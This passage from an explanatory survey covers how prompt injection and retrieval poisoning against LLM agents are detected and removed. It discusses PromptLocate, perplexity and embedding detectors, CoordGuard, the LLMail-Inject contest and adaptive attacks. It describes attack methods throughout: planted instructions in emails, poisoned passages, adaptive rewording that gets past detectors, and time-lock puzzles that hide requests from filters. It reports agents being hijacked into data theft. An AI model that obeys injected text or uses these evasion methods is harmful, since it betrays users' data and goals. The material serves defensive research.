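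Some injected text contains no instruction. For example, the caterer might add a paragraph of praise for the assistant to copy into its answer. PromptLocate looks for such material after each instruction it finds. It uses GPT-2, a small language model, to compute

score = ln *P*(rest | earlier text) − ln *P*(rest | earlier text + suspect passage).

*P* is the probability that GPT-2 gives to the rest of the email, and both terms also include the user's instruction. If the email's price list is less likely after the praise than directly after the greeting, the score is positive and the praise probably doesn't belong. PromptLocate deletes the praise if the remaining text also passes DataSentinel. Without this step, the overlap between the passages PromptLocate found and the true injections fell from 0.97 to 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match.

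### What removal saves

On the seven language tasks, the average overlap ranged from 0.94 to 0.98 for seven kinds of attack, and from 0.86 to 0.96 for eight more that Jia and colleagues designed to confuse PromptLocate. The next table gives results for AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the guarded model.

| AgentDojo setting | Overlap | Attack success, before and after removal | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Tasks completed, after removal |
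|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0.96 | 65% → 0% | 81% | 80% | 81% |
| Travel agency | 0.87 | 54% → 6% | 65% | 37% | 63% |
| Slack workspace | 0.81 | 92% → 5% | 90% | 62% | 71% |
| Office | 0.86 | 23% → 6% | 68% | 30% | 63% |

In the travel and office tasks, removing the injected text restored most of the agent's usefulness. Discarding the whole output would often have removed facts the agent needed. The Slack results were worse because PromptLocate left about a quarter of the injected words in place. These fragments rarely achieved the attacker's goal, but they may have interfered with the user's task.

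These figures apply only when another detector has already flagged the text correctly. Jia and colleagues tested PromptLocate only on texts that contained injections, so the results don't include attacks that the detector missed or harmless passages deleted after a false alarm. On Wang and colleagues' web pages, where DataSentinel flagged nearly everything, PromptLocate's average overlap with the correct answer was only 0.173. Wang and colleagues' own system, WebSentinel, scored 0.987 by having GPT-4o judge suspicious parts of a page in the context of the rest. But they designed its extraction rules around the attacks in that test, so it might do worse on other websites.

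PromptLocate takes about 11 seconds per text on a modest graphics card and 5.8 seconds on a data-center one. This is acceptable if few texts need it, but a high false alarm rate would add a lot of computing time.

The choice between removing and discarding also depends on what the agent can do. If a trace of the caterer's request survives, the party organiser gets a badly ordered list but still has the prices. The same small risk might be unacceptable for an agent that can transfer money. Jia and colleagues describe a dilemma for service providers, who must weigh failed tasks against the occasional surviving attack.

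### Deleting without a separate search

Other methods remove injected text without using a detector to find it. DataFilter is a fine-tuned model that receives the user's instruction and the retrieved text, then reproduces the text without the injection. The instruction helps it keep harmless requests, such as the items in a to-do list that the user wants to read. According to *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, average attack success fell from over 40% to 2.2% and usefulness fell by 1%. The evaluation did not include optimised attacks, so the result isn't directly comparable with PromptLocate's.

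*SPILLWAY* (2026) uses fixed rules instead of a model call, which avoids the delay. When a rule finds a clause that addresses the agent about its task, the system deletes that clause and everything after it in the tool output, including any facts. Another rule matches the template that a benchmark uses for its attacks, so a good score on that benchmark would be weak evidence that the system stops attacks worded differently.

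*A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) removes whole sentences, as the classifier by Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik does. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2025) removes individual tokens, so it could keep a price that appears in the same sentence as an injected request. Its detector checks every input, but the developer can turn off the removal.

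## Flagging retrieved passages that look statistically unusual

Most detectors rely on some knowledge of attacks, such as a list of phrases, labeled examples or a model that tends to follow injected requests. Another approach is to describe normal text and flag whatever departs from it. This is convenient because a company has plenty of harmless documents and few examples of attacks. In principle, it can also catch new kinds of attacks.

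### Poisoned facts and injected instructions

Many of these methods were built for attacks that contain no instructions. Suppose the party organiser's assistant also searches a collection of reviews, and a caterer adds several that falsely claim a competitor has closed. The assistant still follows only the user's instructions, but it leaves the competitor off the list because of the false reviews. A detector that looks for instructions would find none in them.

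The best-known attack of this kind is PoisonedRAG, which plants five passages with a false answer for each question it targets. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) cites a success rate above 90% for it.

Poisoned facts can leave traces that an injected instruction doesn't. The retriever has to select the passages containing them for a particular question, and attackers often plant several passages that agree. The caterer's email is already relevant to the question, and the attacker needs to plant only one sentence in it. A method that detects poisoned facts well may therefore miss an injected instruction.

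### How predictable the words are

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(*t*ᵢ)),

where *p*(*t*ᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to the *i*th token after the earlier ones. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.25, the perplexity is 4.5, as if the model had chosen each time among four or five equally likely tokens. If the last probability is 0.0001 instead, the perplexity is 32.

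Normal perplexity depends on the kind of text. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) puts typical perplexity under GPT-2 at 20 to 40 for web text and 50 to 80 for technical documentation. A threshold suited to web pages would therefore flag many technical documents.

Perplexity is also an average, so a short injection has little effect on a long text's score. Suppose 280 tokens of an email have a perplexity of 33 and a planted passage of 20 tokens has a perplexity of 400. The whole email then has a perplexity of 39, which is still normal for web text. Scoring short windows separately would help, but it would also cause more false alarms. Perplexity is best at detecting strings that a program has optimised token by token, since these often look like gibberish. It is less likely to flag the caterer's sentence, which is ordinary English.

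### Ten defences on four document collections

Kumar and Sahaym tested a GPT-2 perplexity threshold and other defences that screen passages after retrieval. They count ten defences, but three of these are the same classifier, which they trained themselves, with different decision rules. They used four collections of 21,000 to 34,000 documents, covering general knowledge, medicine, finance and law. For the general collection, they used the original PoisonedRAG attack passages, which a language model had written. For the other three, they generated new passages from PoisonedRAG's template.

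The researchers set the perplexity threshold at the 99th percentile of harmless retrieved passages. This threshold missed every original PoisonedRAG passage but only 6.2% of the passages regenerated for the medical collection. AUROC was 0.773 for the original passages and 0.993 for the medical ones. The researchers attribute the difference to the collections and to how the poisoned passages were written. The medical result is therefore weak evidence that perplexity would catch real attacks, because attackers can write their passages with a language model, as PoisonedRAG did.

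For the original passages, perplexity had a moderate AUROC but gave no useful threshold. A poisoned passage had a higher perplexity than a random harmless one about 77% of the time, but none scored higher than the most unusual harmless passages. A threshold that flagged 5% of harmless passages still missed 81% of the poisoned ones.

The table gives results at each detector's own threshold. RAGuard combines perplexity with similarity to the question, DRS looks for embeddings that deviate in unusual directions, and TrustRAG and RAGDefender look for groups of similar passages. The last two rows show trivial detectors that the researchers added for comparison.

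| Detector | General: poison missed | General: harmless flagged | General, question removed: poison missed | Medical: poison missed | Medical: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% | 0.5% | 100% | 6.2% | 0% |
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 6.5% | 76.3% | 0% | 11.5% |
| DRS | 85.4% | 15.4% | 93.0% | 70.0% | 3.5% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 14.9% | 7.0% | 0% | 1.4% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 2.5% | 17.2% | 0% | 5.5% |
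| Contains the question | 0% | 2.5% | 88.2% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Length only | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The trivial detectors do so well because of how researchers build the poisoned passages. PoisonedRAG's code starts every poisoned passage with the target question, which helps the retriever find the passage. A detector can therefore catch them all by checking for the question. In the medical collection, the poisoned passages are also much shorter than the real ones, so word counts separate the two perfectly.

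When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from the poisoned passages and changed nothing else, the retriever still selected 93% of them for their target questions. RAGuard's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, and its miss rate rose from 19% to 76%. Perplexity's miss rate stayed at 100%, and its AUROC fell to 0.729.

This shortcut affects much of the published evidence. The researchers surveyed 21 evaluations. At least eight used poisoned passages containing the target question, and five others used poisoned passages with unusual length or repetition. Twelve of the 21 reported no false positive rate at the threshold the defence would use.

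### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

A change in the attack can also shift the scores of poisoned passages without changing how they rank against harmless ones. Suppose harmless passages score between 0.01 and 0.05 and poisoned ones score 0.99. If a change in length lowers the poisoned scores to 0.2, they still exceed every harmless score, so AUROC is still 1, but a threshold of 0.5 now misses every poisoned passage.

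Kumar and Sahaym's classifier had learned to classify short medical passages as poisoned. When they padded the poisoned passages to a normal length with shuffled words, AUROC was still 0.953, but the classifier missed 98.6% of the passages at its usual threshold. At a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless passages, it would have missed only 32%.

Developers can partly fix this kind of failure by setting the threshold from harmless passages. When the padding was ordinary prose, this reduced the miss rate from 98% to 75% and added 1.5 percentage points of false alarms. No threshold could help when the researchers both changed the length and removed the question, because AUROC fell to 0.503. But the retriever then selected only 18% of the poisoned passages, so the attack mostly failed too.

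The exact rates are uncertain. Each collection had only 40 test questions, and the researchers set thresholds from at most 200 harmless passages, so a 99th-percentile threshold depends on the two highest scores. They also had to reimplement most of the defences, though they ran the released code of TrustRAG and RAGDefender. Those two still removed 98% and 83% of the original poison after the researchers deleted the question from it. But removing poison can leave the user with no passages. When the poison included the question, it filled all five places in the model's input for 86 of 100 questions, and TrustRAG returned no passages for 84.

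### Distance from a clean version

Embeddings let a detector look for unusual meaning instead of unusual wording. A simple detector flags documents whose embeddings are far from the collection's average vector, as measured by cosine distance. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity that a retriever uses. It is 0.04 for (3, 4) and (4, 3), which point in nearly the same direction, and 1 for (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are at right angles.

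*Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measures the embedding distance between a suspect email and a clean version of the same email. In a test on about 51,600 pairs, half of which included an injection, the method caught about 95% of injected emails with the three larger embedding models and reportedly flagged 2.2% to 5.5% of clean ones. The false alarm rate may be slightly higher for two of these models, since their reported precision implies 3% to 4% rather than just over 2%.

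In use, the clean version would be hard to obtain. GPT-3.5 produced it in the test by rewriting each attack, but the party organiser's assistant has only the email that the caterer sent. The assistant could have a language model rewrite every email and then measure the change, but this would add a model call to each check, and rewriting would also change harmless emails somewhat.

In four of the five examples that Sekar and colleagues print, the "clean" rewrite still asks for the email that the attacker wanted the assistant to send. The rewriting mostly removed odd formatting, false claims of authority and garbled text, so the distance may measure these features more than the presence of an instruction. The method also uses attack examples, since the researchers fine-tuned the embedding models on labeled pairs.

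### Learning from harmless text only

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) presents T3, a detector that learns only from harmless text. T3 uses three embedding models to compare a new prompt with about 40,000 harmless ones, and flags the new prompt if too few of them are nearby. A few hundred harmless examples were enough for good results on most of the paper's tests.

At a threshold that caught 95% of offensive posts in one collection, T3 wrongly flagged 2% of harmless texts. At the same catch rate on six collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks, it wrongly flagged 45% to 88% of harmless texts for five of them, depending on the collection and the version of T3, and 16% to 17% for the sixth.

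The good result is also less impressive than it seems, because the harmful texts were social media posts while the harmless ones were instructions to chatbots. T3 might have flagged a harmless post too, just because it didn't resemble an instruction. Fomin found this problem with datasets that contain only one class. Ganguly and colleagues also tested prompts, not retrieved passages. In an email assistant, normal text would be ordinary mail, which already contains many requests.

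### Passages that agree too well

When several passages support the same false answer, an accurate passage can look like the unusual one. Li, Guo and Xu (2027), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, planted three such false passages for each question and gave the model the top five results. Those five included at least one planted passage in 94% of cases and all three in 53%. Filtering out the least relevant passages removed every planted passage in only 8% of attacks, and filtering out the most isolated passages did so in only 17%.

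Their detector, CoordGuard, looks for a group of passages that are similar to one another and relevant to the question. For each pair of passages *i* and *j*, it computes

*W*ᵢⱼ = *S*ᵢⱼ × min(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ),

where *S*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between the passages and *s*ᵢ is the similarity of passage *i* to the question. Two passages with a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and 0.8 and 0.7 to the question, get 0.63. If the less relevant passage has a similarity of only 0.3 to the question, they get 0.27. CoordGuard links the pairs that are well above the median for that question and scores each linked group:

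score = average similarity within the group × average relevance × ln(1 + size).

Three passages with an average similarity of 0.9 and relevance of 0.8 score 1.0, while two such passages score 0.79. The detector removes the group with the highest score, either every time or only when the score exceeds a threshold set on harmless retrievals.

| Setting | Attack success | Correct answers without an attack |
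|---|---|---|
| No defence | 57.6% | 32.8% |
| Always remove the group | 16.7% | 19.2% |
| Remove it above the threshold | 33.1% | 31.5% |

Attack success here is measured only on questions for which poisoned text reached the model. The last two rows use different embedding models, so the difference in their results isn't due to the threshold alone.

Removing the group every time often discards harmless passages, because CoordGuard finds a group in about 90% of harmless retrievals. Across seven embedding models, the score separated poisoned from harmless retrievals with an AUROC of only 0.66 to 0.74. Passages often agree because they describe the same fact. In 80% of the harmless cases where CoordGuard made the answer worse, the evidence came from a single source whose passages formed the group.

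CoordGuard can miss a single poisoned passage because there is no second one to group it with. In a controlled comparison, it reduced attack success from 54% to 7% when two planted passages reached the model, but only from 48% to 21% when one did. The caterer needs to send only one email, and several honest offers about catering and prices could form a group. CoordGuard would then remove those offers and might leave the planted sentence.

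*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to look for agreement. Its detector finds the words in each passage that most influence the model's answer, and flags a retrieval if the same words recur across passages. It wrongly flagged 13% of ordinary harmless retrievals, but 39% of those in which at least three passages supported the correct answer. The 39% figure comes from only 17 questions, each tested on three models.

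### Attention concentrated on one document

D-SCAN looks for unusual behaviour in the model as it answers. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, found that poisoned passages made models more confident in their answers, so a detector that waits for signs of uncertainty would miss them. The attention weights were more informative. D-SCAN adds up the attention that the answer's tokens give to each document, divides it by the document's length, and converts the results into shares *w*ₖ that add up to 1. It then computes the entropy,

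*H* = −Σ *w*ₖ ln *w*ₖ,

which is highest when the shares are equal. Five documents with equal shares give 1.61. If one has 80% and the others have 5% each, the entropy is 0.78.

Ren and colleagues replaced two of five harmless documents with poisoned ones and trained a linear classifier on entropy and related measures. On three sets of questions, its AUROC was 0.83 to 0.93 when the model answered each question ten times and 0.80 to 0.88 when it answered once. The classifier needs labeled attacks for training and access to the model's attention weights.

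Document length may explain part of this result. Kumar and Sahaym found that the poisoned documents in D-SCAN's data had 119 to 162 words, while the clean ones all had 100. Word count alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.999. The test can't rule out that D-SCAN relied on length, though these findings don't prove that it did.

The questions also required facts from several documents, so a normal answer would spread the model's attention. But if the party organiser asks what one caterer charges, the model should concentrate on that caterer's email. Low entropy would then suggest that it had found the right document.

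### Vocabulary that is normal in one collection

Thornton compared detectors on Wikipedia articles and on a question-and-answer forum about computer security. Words such as "bypass" and "injection" are rare in an encyclopedia but common on the forum, so attacks that use them look normal there. A detector based on rare words had an F1 score of 0.400 on Wikipedia and 0.010 on the forum. A detector based on distance from the collection's average embedding scored 0.182 and 0.014.

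The best method measured what share of a document's retrievals came from sensitive questions, without using the document's text. Its F1 was 0.632 on Wikipedia and 0.171 on the forum. The method needs a history of queries, so it can't flag an email that has just arrived.

The comparison is exploratory, with nine attacks per collection, and the F1 scores may exaggerate the gap. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the rare-word detector caught all the poisoned documents on Wikipedia and two thirds of those on the forum. That two-thirds figure is hard to reconcile with an F1 as low as 0.010. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it applies to injected instructions too. A security team's document store contains many quoted commands to language models, so another one would hardly stand out.

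### What a sample of harmless text can establish

Developers can control the false alarm rate using only harmless text. Li and colleagues scored 500 harmless retrievals and had CoordGuard act on a new retrieval only when at most about 10% of the 500 scored as high. It then acted on 9.6% of other harmless retrievals, close to the intended rate. The rate holds only while new retrievals resemble the sample, so a developer must repeat the measurement after changing the retriever or the document collection.

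The same sample can't show how many attacks the detector will miss. In this test, CoordGuard acted on 51% of attacked retrievals, which the researchers could measure only because they had planted the attacks. An unusual score is therefore better treated as a reason to check a text more closely than as proof of an attack, especially where injections are rare and most unusual texts are harmless. The caterer's sentence would probably pass because business mail is full of polite requests, but the detector might flag a genuine offer in a language the company seldom receives.

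## The LLMail-Inject contest and attackers who adapt to the detector

Most tests of detectors use attacks written in advance, but a real attacker may notice that an attempt has failed, change the wording and try again. In December 2024, Microsoft opened a public contest that let people do this against a simulated email assistant. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest and its results. Participants wrote emails that the assistant would read while working on a user's request. An attack succeeded if the assistant then sent a particular message to a particular address.

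### Four scenarios and five defences

In the first two scenarios, the user asks for a summary of the latest two or ten emails, which always include the attacker's. In the other two, the user asks about a topic and a retriever selects the ten most relevant emails, so the attacker also has to write an email that the retriever will select. The last scenario simulates data theft, because the attacker must get the assistant to copy a profit forecast from another email into its message.

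The organisers protected two models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, with five defences. Three were detectors: Microsoft's commercial text classifier Prompt Shield, an LLM judge, and TaskTracker, which compares the model's hidden states before and after it reads the emails. The fourth, spotlighting, marks the retrieved text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. The fifth combined the other four. Four scenarios, two models and five defences made 40 separate challenges.

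Participants knew how the defences worked, and after each submission they learned which stages it had passed. They could not see the assistant's answer, its standing instructions or the exact name of its email tool. Failed attempts carried no penalty. An outsider attacking a real company would usually get much less feedback, so the contest was a fairly severe test of the defences.

The first phase lasted eight weeks and drew 370,724 submissions from 292 teams. The organisers then strengthened the defences and ran a second, five-week phase, which drew another 90,916. In all, 839 people took part.

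### From retrieval to the completed action

To succeed, an email had to reach the model, go undetected and make the assistant call its email tool with the right recipient and content. The organisers also recorded what the assistant did with flagged emails, so they could count the attacks that would have worked without a detector. The table gives approximate numbers for the first phase.

| Stage reached | Not flagged | Flagged |
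|---|---|---|
| Submitted and screened | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Assistant called the email tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Recipient was right | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| Content was right too | 3,000 | 21,400 |

The detectors caught about 21,400 submissions that had met every other requirement, seven times as many as got past them. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) report in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* that 0.814% of all submissions in the first phase fully succeeded, and 0.337% in the second.

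The assistant called the tool for 19% of flagged emails and 4% of unflagged emails. Abdelnabi and colleagues see this as a trade-off, since wording that escapes a detector may also be less effective on the model. But the comparison exaggerates the trade-off because the unflagged group includes every submission to the challenges that used only spotlighting, which has no detector and prevents many tool calls. The group probably also includes many harmless messages that participants sent to explore the defences.

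### Results by defence

The first column of the next table gives the share of teams attempting the data-theft scenario with GPT-4o-mini that eventually succeeded. The second gives the average number of failed attempts before a team's first success. For the third, the organisers reran the detectors on 25,323 first-phase attacks that had triggered the email tool. The last column is based on 1,000 ordinary emails from the Enron collection.

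| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Attempts before success | Attacks caught | Enron emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 60.4% | 0% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | – | – | – |
| TaskTracker (Phi-3) | 44% | 159 | 76.1% | 4.0% |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% | 5.0% |
| All together | 17% | – | 99.8% | 10.0% |

The judge caught 99.4% of the 25,323 attacks and missed only about 150, yet nearly a third of the teams beat it. This was possible because many of the attacks were aimed at other defences, and a team needed only one email that the judge missed to succeed. A TPR measured on a fixed collection is therefore weak evidence of whether a determined attacker can get through.

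The average numbers of attempts are rough, because they leave out teams that never succeeded and a few very persistent teams raise them. For the judge, the standard deviation was 948 attempts, nearly twice the mean.

The detectors also had different false positive rates, so the table doesn't show which would catch the most attacks at the same false positive rate. The classifier might have caught more attacks if the organisers had set it to flag 5% of Enron emails. Combining the detectors stopped more teams, but it would also have flagged one ordinary email in ten.

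For the second phase, the organisers updated the classifier, the judge's prompt and TaskTracker's models. They also blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks and gave the assistant stricter instructions. No submission beat the full set of defences protecting GPT-4o-mini, but at least three teams beat the same set protecting Phi-3. The organisers made all these changes at once, so nobody can tell which helped most. The original classifier's detection rate fell to 42.5% on second-phase attacks that triggered the tool, which suggests that the attacks had become harder for it to recognise.

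### A low success rate and a persistent attacker

A success rate below 1% can sound like good protection. But if every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

| Attempts | First phase (*p* = 0.814%) | Second phase (*p* = 0.337%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 56% | 29% |
| 500 | 98% | 82% |

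The attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once after 85 attempts at the first rate and 206 at the second. An attacker who emails 500 employees once each could benefit in the same way, if compromising one assistant is enough.

The independence assumption is unrealistic, and the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. Sending nearly the same email again will often produce the same failure. Success rates also differ between attackers and between defences. Suppose half of all attackers succeed 1.628% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 0.814%, but only about 50% of attackers succeed within 500 attempts, instead of the 98% the formula predicts. However, an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts.

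Tests by CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI systems, show both effects. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, tested an agent that ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Five kinds of attack in AgentDojo succeeded 57% of the time on average. Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average to 80%. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, almost every attack would have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts, so some attacks must have been much harder than others. When testers developed new attacks for that model, the success rate on user tasks they had set aside was 81%, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack.

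Public contests have since become a regular way to look for such attacks. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that the security firm Gray Swan has run repeatedly since late 2025, with scenarios that include data theft and unwanted payments.

### A detector trained on the contest's attacks

Hashmi and colleagues used the contest data to train a new detector for email agents. It combines scores for the words in a text, a classifier for each later stage of the attack, hand-written rules, and a check for actions requested by the email but not by the user.

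The first test was whether simple text classifiers could predict how far a submission would get. With training and test examples drawn at random from the contest, a classifier that predicted tool calls had an F1 score of 0.527. When it was trained on the first phase and tested on the second, F1 fell to 0.077. For a classifier that predicted full success, F1 fell from 0.167 to zero. Some of this decline was inevitable, because the organisers had changed the defences between phases and the same email could now have a different outcome. But a company that deploys a detector faces a similar problem when it updates its assistant or when attackers change their methods.

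Hashmi and colleagues conclude that the last stages are easier to predict. Once the assistant had called the tool, their classifier predicted whether the recipient was right with an F1 of 0.939, even in the second phase. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because about 84% of tool calls in the first phase had the right recipient, so always guessing "right" there would have scored about 0.91. The classifier's AUROC in the second phase was only 0.625.

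A detector trained on the contest's emails and BIPIA flagged 65.2% of NotInject, the collection of harmless texts with words typical of attacks. PIGuard's developers had found the same problem. After the researchers added part of NotInject to the training data, the detector flagged 0.6% of the rest. It still recognised the contest's attacks, and its F1 on BIPIA fell only from 0.770 to 0.730. However, the NotInject texts all come from the same generator, and Shire and Kim's results suggest that this improvement may not carry over to a company's own mail.

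The complete detector also had trouble with unfamiliar attacks. The researchers tried a strict threshold to limit false alarms and a looser one to select texts for review. They compared both with GPT-4.1-mini as an LLM judge.

| Detector | NotInject texts flagged | NVIDIA agent attacks caught | F1 on BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| New detector, strict | 2.1% | 2.3% | 0.732 |
| New detector, for review | 27.7% | 100% | 0.745 |
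| GPT-4.1-mini judge | 1.5% | 75.2% | 0.630 |

The two settings use slightly different combinations of components, but neither would suit an agent that has to screen unfamiliar attacks automatically. The NVIDIA collection contains only attacks, so catching all of them doesn't show that the detector can distinguish them from harmless tool outputs. The new detector has the advantage of running locally, without a language model call for every email. But Hashmi and colleagues found that an attacker who knew its learned weights could make it miss attacks.

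### The same detectors against fixed and adaptive attacks

*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on the same detector, which the contest did not do directly. The detector was Attention Tracker, which detects attention moving from the user's task to the retrieved text. The adaptive attacker had full access to the guarded model and could optimise an injection against both the model and the detector.

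| Test collection | False alarms | Fixed attacks missed | Adaptive attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | 0% | 0% | 66% to 96% |
| MMLU-PI | 0% | 69% | 100% |

The range depends on how much of the injected text the attacker could change. Every injection that escaped detection also made the model give the attacker's answer. The adaptive tests used only 50 and 25 cases, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

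On MMLU-PI, Attention Tracker already missed 69% of the fixed attacks because its threshold was too high. Its AUROC was 1.00, meaning it ranked every attack above the harmless texts, so a lower threshold would have caught the fixed attacks and perhaps some of the adaptive ones. Prompt Guard 1 caught every fixed attack in both collections but also flagged 89% and 84% of the harmless texts.

Geng and colleagues tested four detectors against an attacker who could not inspect any model's internals. The attacker submitted injections, observed the system's responses and used a small language model to revise the injections. An attack counted as successful only if it got past the detector and made the guarded model do what the attacker wanted. The table averages results over 13 datasets.

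| Detector | Task score without attacks | Success of plain fixed requests | Success of forceful fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 56% | 72% | 99% |
| PIGuard | 0.72 | 27% | 22% | 79% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.66 | 30% | 25% | 92% |
| DataSentinel | 0.55 | 26% | 12% | 45% |
| Attention Tracker | 0.15 | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Attack success also rose without a detector, so part of the increase came from injections that were more effective against the guarded model. Attention Tracker stopped nearly everything, including the user's own tasks. Its task score was zero on most datasets, although it had raised no false alarms in the tests by Jia and colleagues. Its default threshold evidently doesn't suit every kind of text.

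DataSentinel's average of 45% is also misleading. On four sets of short texts, it rarely interfered with harmless tasks, but 78% to 84% of adaptive attacks succeeded. On some sets of long documents, few attacks succeeded because it blocked most of the harmless documents too. On one of these sets, the task score fell from 1.00 to 0.08.

Liu and colleagues, who developed DataSentinel, had reported much better results, finding that it could still detect most injections optimised to evade it. Their attacker had full access to both models, while Geng and colleagues' attacker had only the system's responses. The injected tasks also differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that giving an attacker more access doesn't always make a test harder. The attack method and the number of attempts matter too.

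Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest study of this kind, *The Attacker Moves Second*. They got past twelve published defences, most of them with attack success rates above 90%.

A developer can respond by training the detector on the new attacks. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports doing this with WARD-2B, a small detector for agents that use websites. Before retraining, the attacks compromised two types of agent in 91.5% and 87.0% of runs. Afterward, none succeeded. But the false alarm rate on pages where legitimate notices replaced the attacks rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one agent and 76.7% for the other. The retrained detector apparently learned to recognise the pop-ups that carried the attacks. Adding harmless pop-ups to the training data might have reduced the false alarms, as harmless examples did for other detectors.

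### A proof about fast filters

These experiments don't show whether a better filter could stop every attack. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no sufficiently fast filter can. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve.

A common puzzle is to square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number *n* each time. If *n* is 77 and the starting number is 2, the remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and so on, and the tenth is 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can skip most of the work. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power of 1,024, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, so the answer is the same as for 2⁴, which is 16. In a real puzzle, *n* is too large to factor in practice and the number of squarings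 is enormous. Cryptographers believe that anyone who doesn't know the factors has to do the squarings one after another, so even many computers would not help much.

Ball and colleagues use such a puzzle to hide a harmful request in a prompt that looks harmless. The guarded model has enough time to solve the puzzle and carry out the request, but a much faster filter does not, and without the solution it cannot tell the prompt from an ordinary one. The filter's TPR on these prompts is therefore practically equal to its FPR, so if it lets through nearly all harmless prompts, it must also let through nearly all of these harmful ones.

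The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that harmless prompts are varied enough, and that the filter is much faster than the model and cannot access the model's internals while in use. Small text classifiers such as PIGuard meet the last two conditions. The proof also relies on an unusual guarded model, which Ball and colleagues construct to look for hidden puzzles and follow the instructions it finds. They acknowledge that this behaviour is contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them.

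The theorem doesn't show that any ordinary assistant behaves this way, or how often a filter would fail in practice. It doesn't cover detectors that read the guarded model's hidden states, and it leaves open whether a filter about as powerful as the model could work. Ball and colleagues have further results for stronger filters, but these require the model to share a secret with the attacker or publish an encryption key. The main theorem concerns prompts in general, but its reasoning applies to retrieved text if the guarded model would solve a puzzle it found there. Even then, a limit on the agent's tools could prevent harm.

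In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) rely less on cryptography. They argue that an attacker can always invent circumstances in which a forbidden action looks legitimate. If the defender tightens the rules in response, the system will also block legitimate actions. Their argument seems closer to the difficulty with ordinary email, where a request to forward an invoice may be honest or fraudulent depending on facts the email doesn't contain.

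*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) gives another impossibility result, this one for defences wrapped around a model. Its first theorem guarantees only that some inputs remain exactly at the threshold between safe and unsafe behaviour. The paper acknowledges that this is harmless if behaviour at the threshold is acceptable.

### What detectors cost an attacker

A detector can be worth having even if a skilled attacker can beat it. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that detectors are easy to deploy and can block unsophisticated attacks. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were fixed texts, and whoever wrote them had probably never tested them against a particular detector.

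Detectors also make attacks more work. In the contest, teams that beat the judge needed nearly six times as many attempts on average as teams that beat the text classifier. The extra work may discourage someone who would gain little from an attack, such as a caterer who wants to be first on a list. It hinders an attacker less if they can automate the attempts, as Geng and colleagues did with a model of only 4 billion parameters. If the detector can be downloaded, an attacker can also practise on their own copy without alerting anyone.

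An attacker who has to practise on the live system is likely to have some attempts flagged. The contest's text classifier caught about 60% of the attacks that triggered the email tool. If it caught each attack independently at that rate, the chance of flagging at least one of ten would be 1 − 0.4¹⁰, or 99.99%. The real chance would be lower because a classifier that misses one email tends to miss similar ones, but a flagged early attempt could still warn a security team before a later one succeeds.

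The warning is useful only if someone notices it. At the contest's settings, the combined detectors would raise about 100 false alarms per 1,000 ordinary emails, so someone could easily miss a single real alert. Several flagged emails from the same unfamiliar sender would be easier to notice, but an attacker could avoid that pattern by using a different address each time.

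## Scanning web pages for Anthropic's browser agent

LLMail-Inject used a simulated email assistant, but Anthropic has published attack rates for a product that people use. The product is a browser extension in which its model Claude reads websites, clicks buttons and fills in forms. Browser agents are especially exposed because every page, embedded document and advertisement they load can carry an injection. An agent that obeys an injection can open other sites, submit forms and download files.

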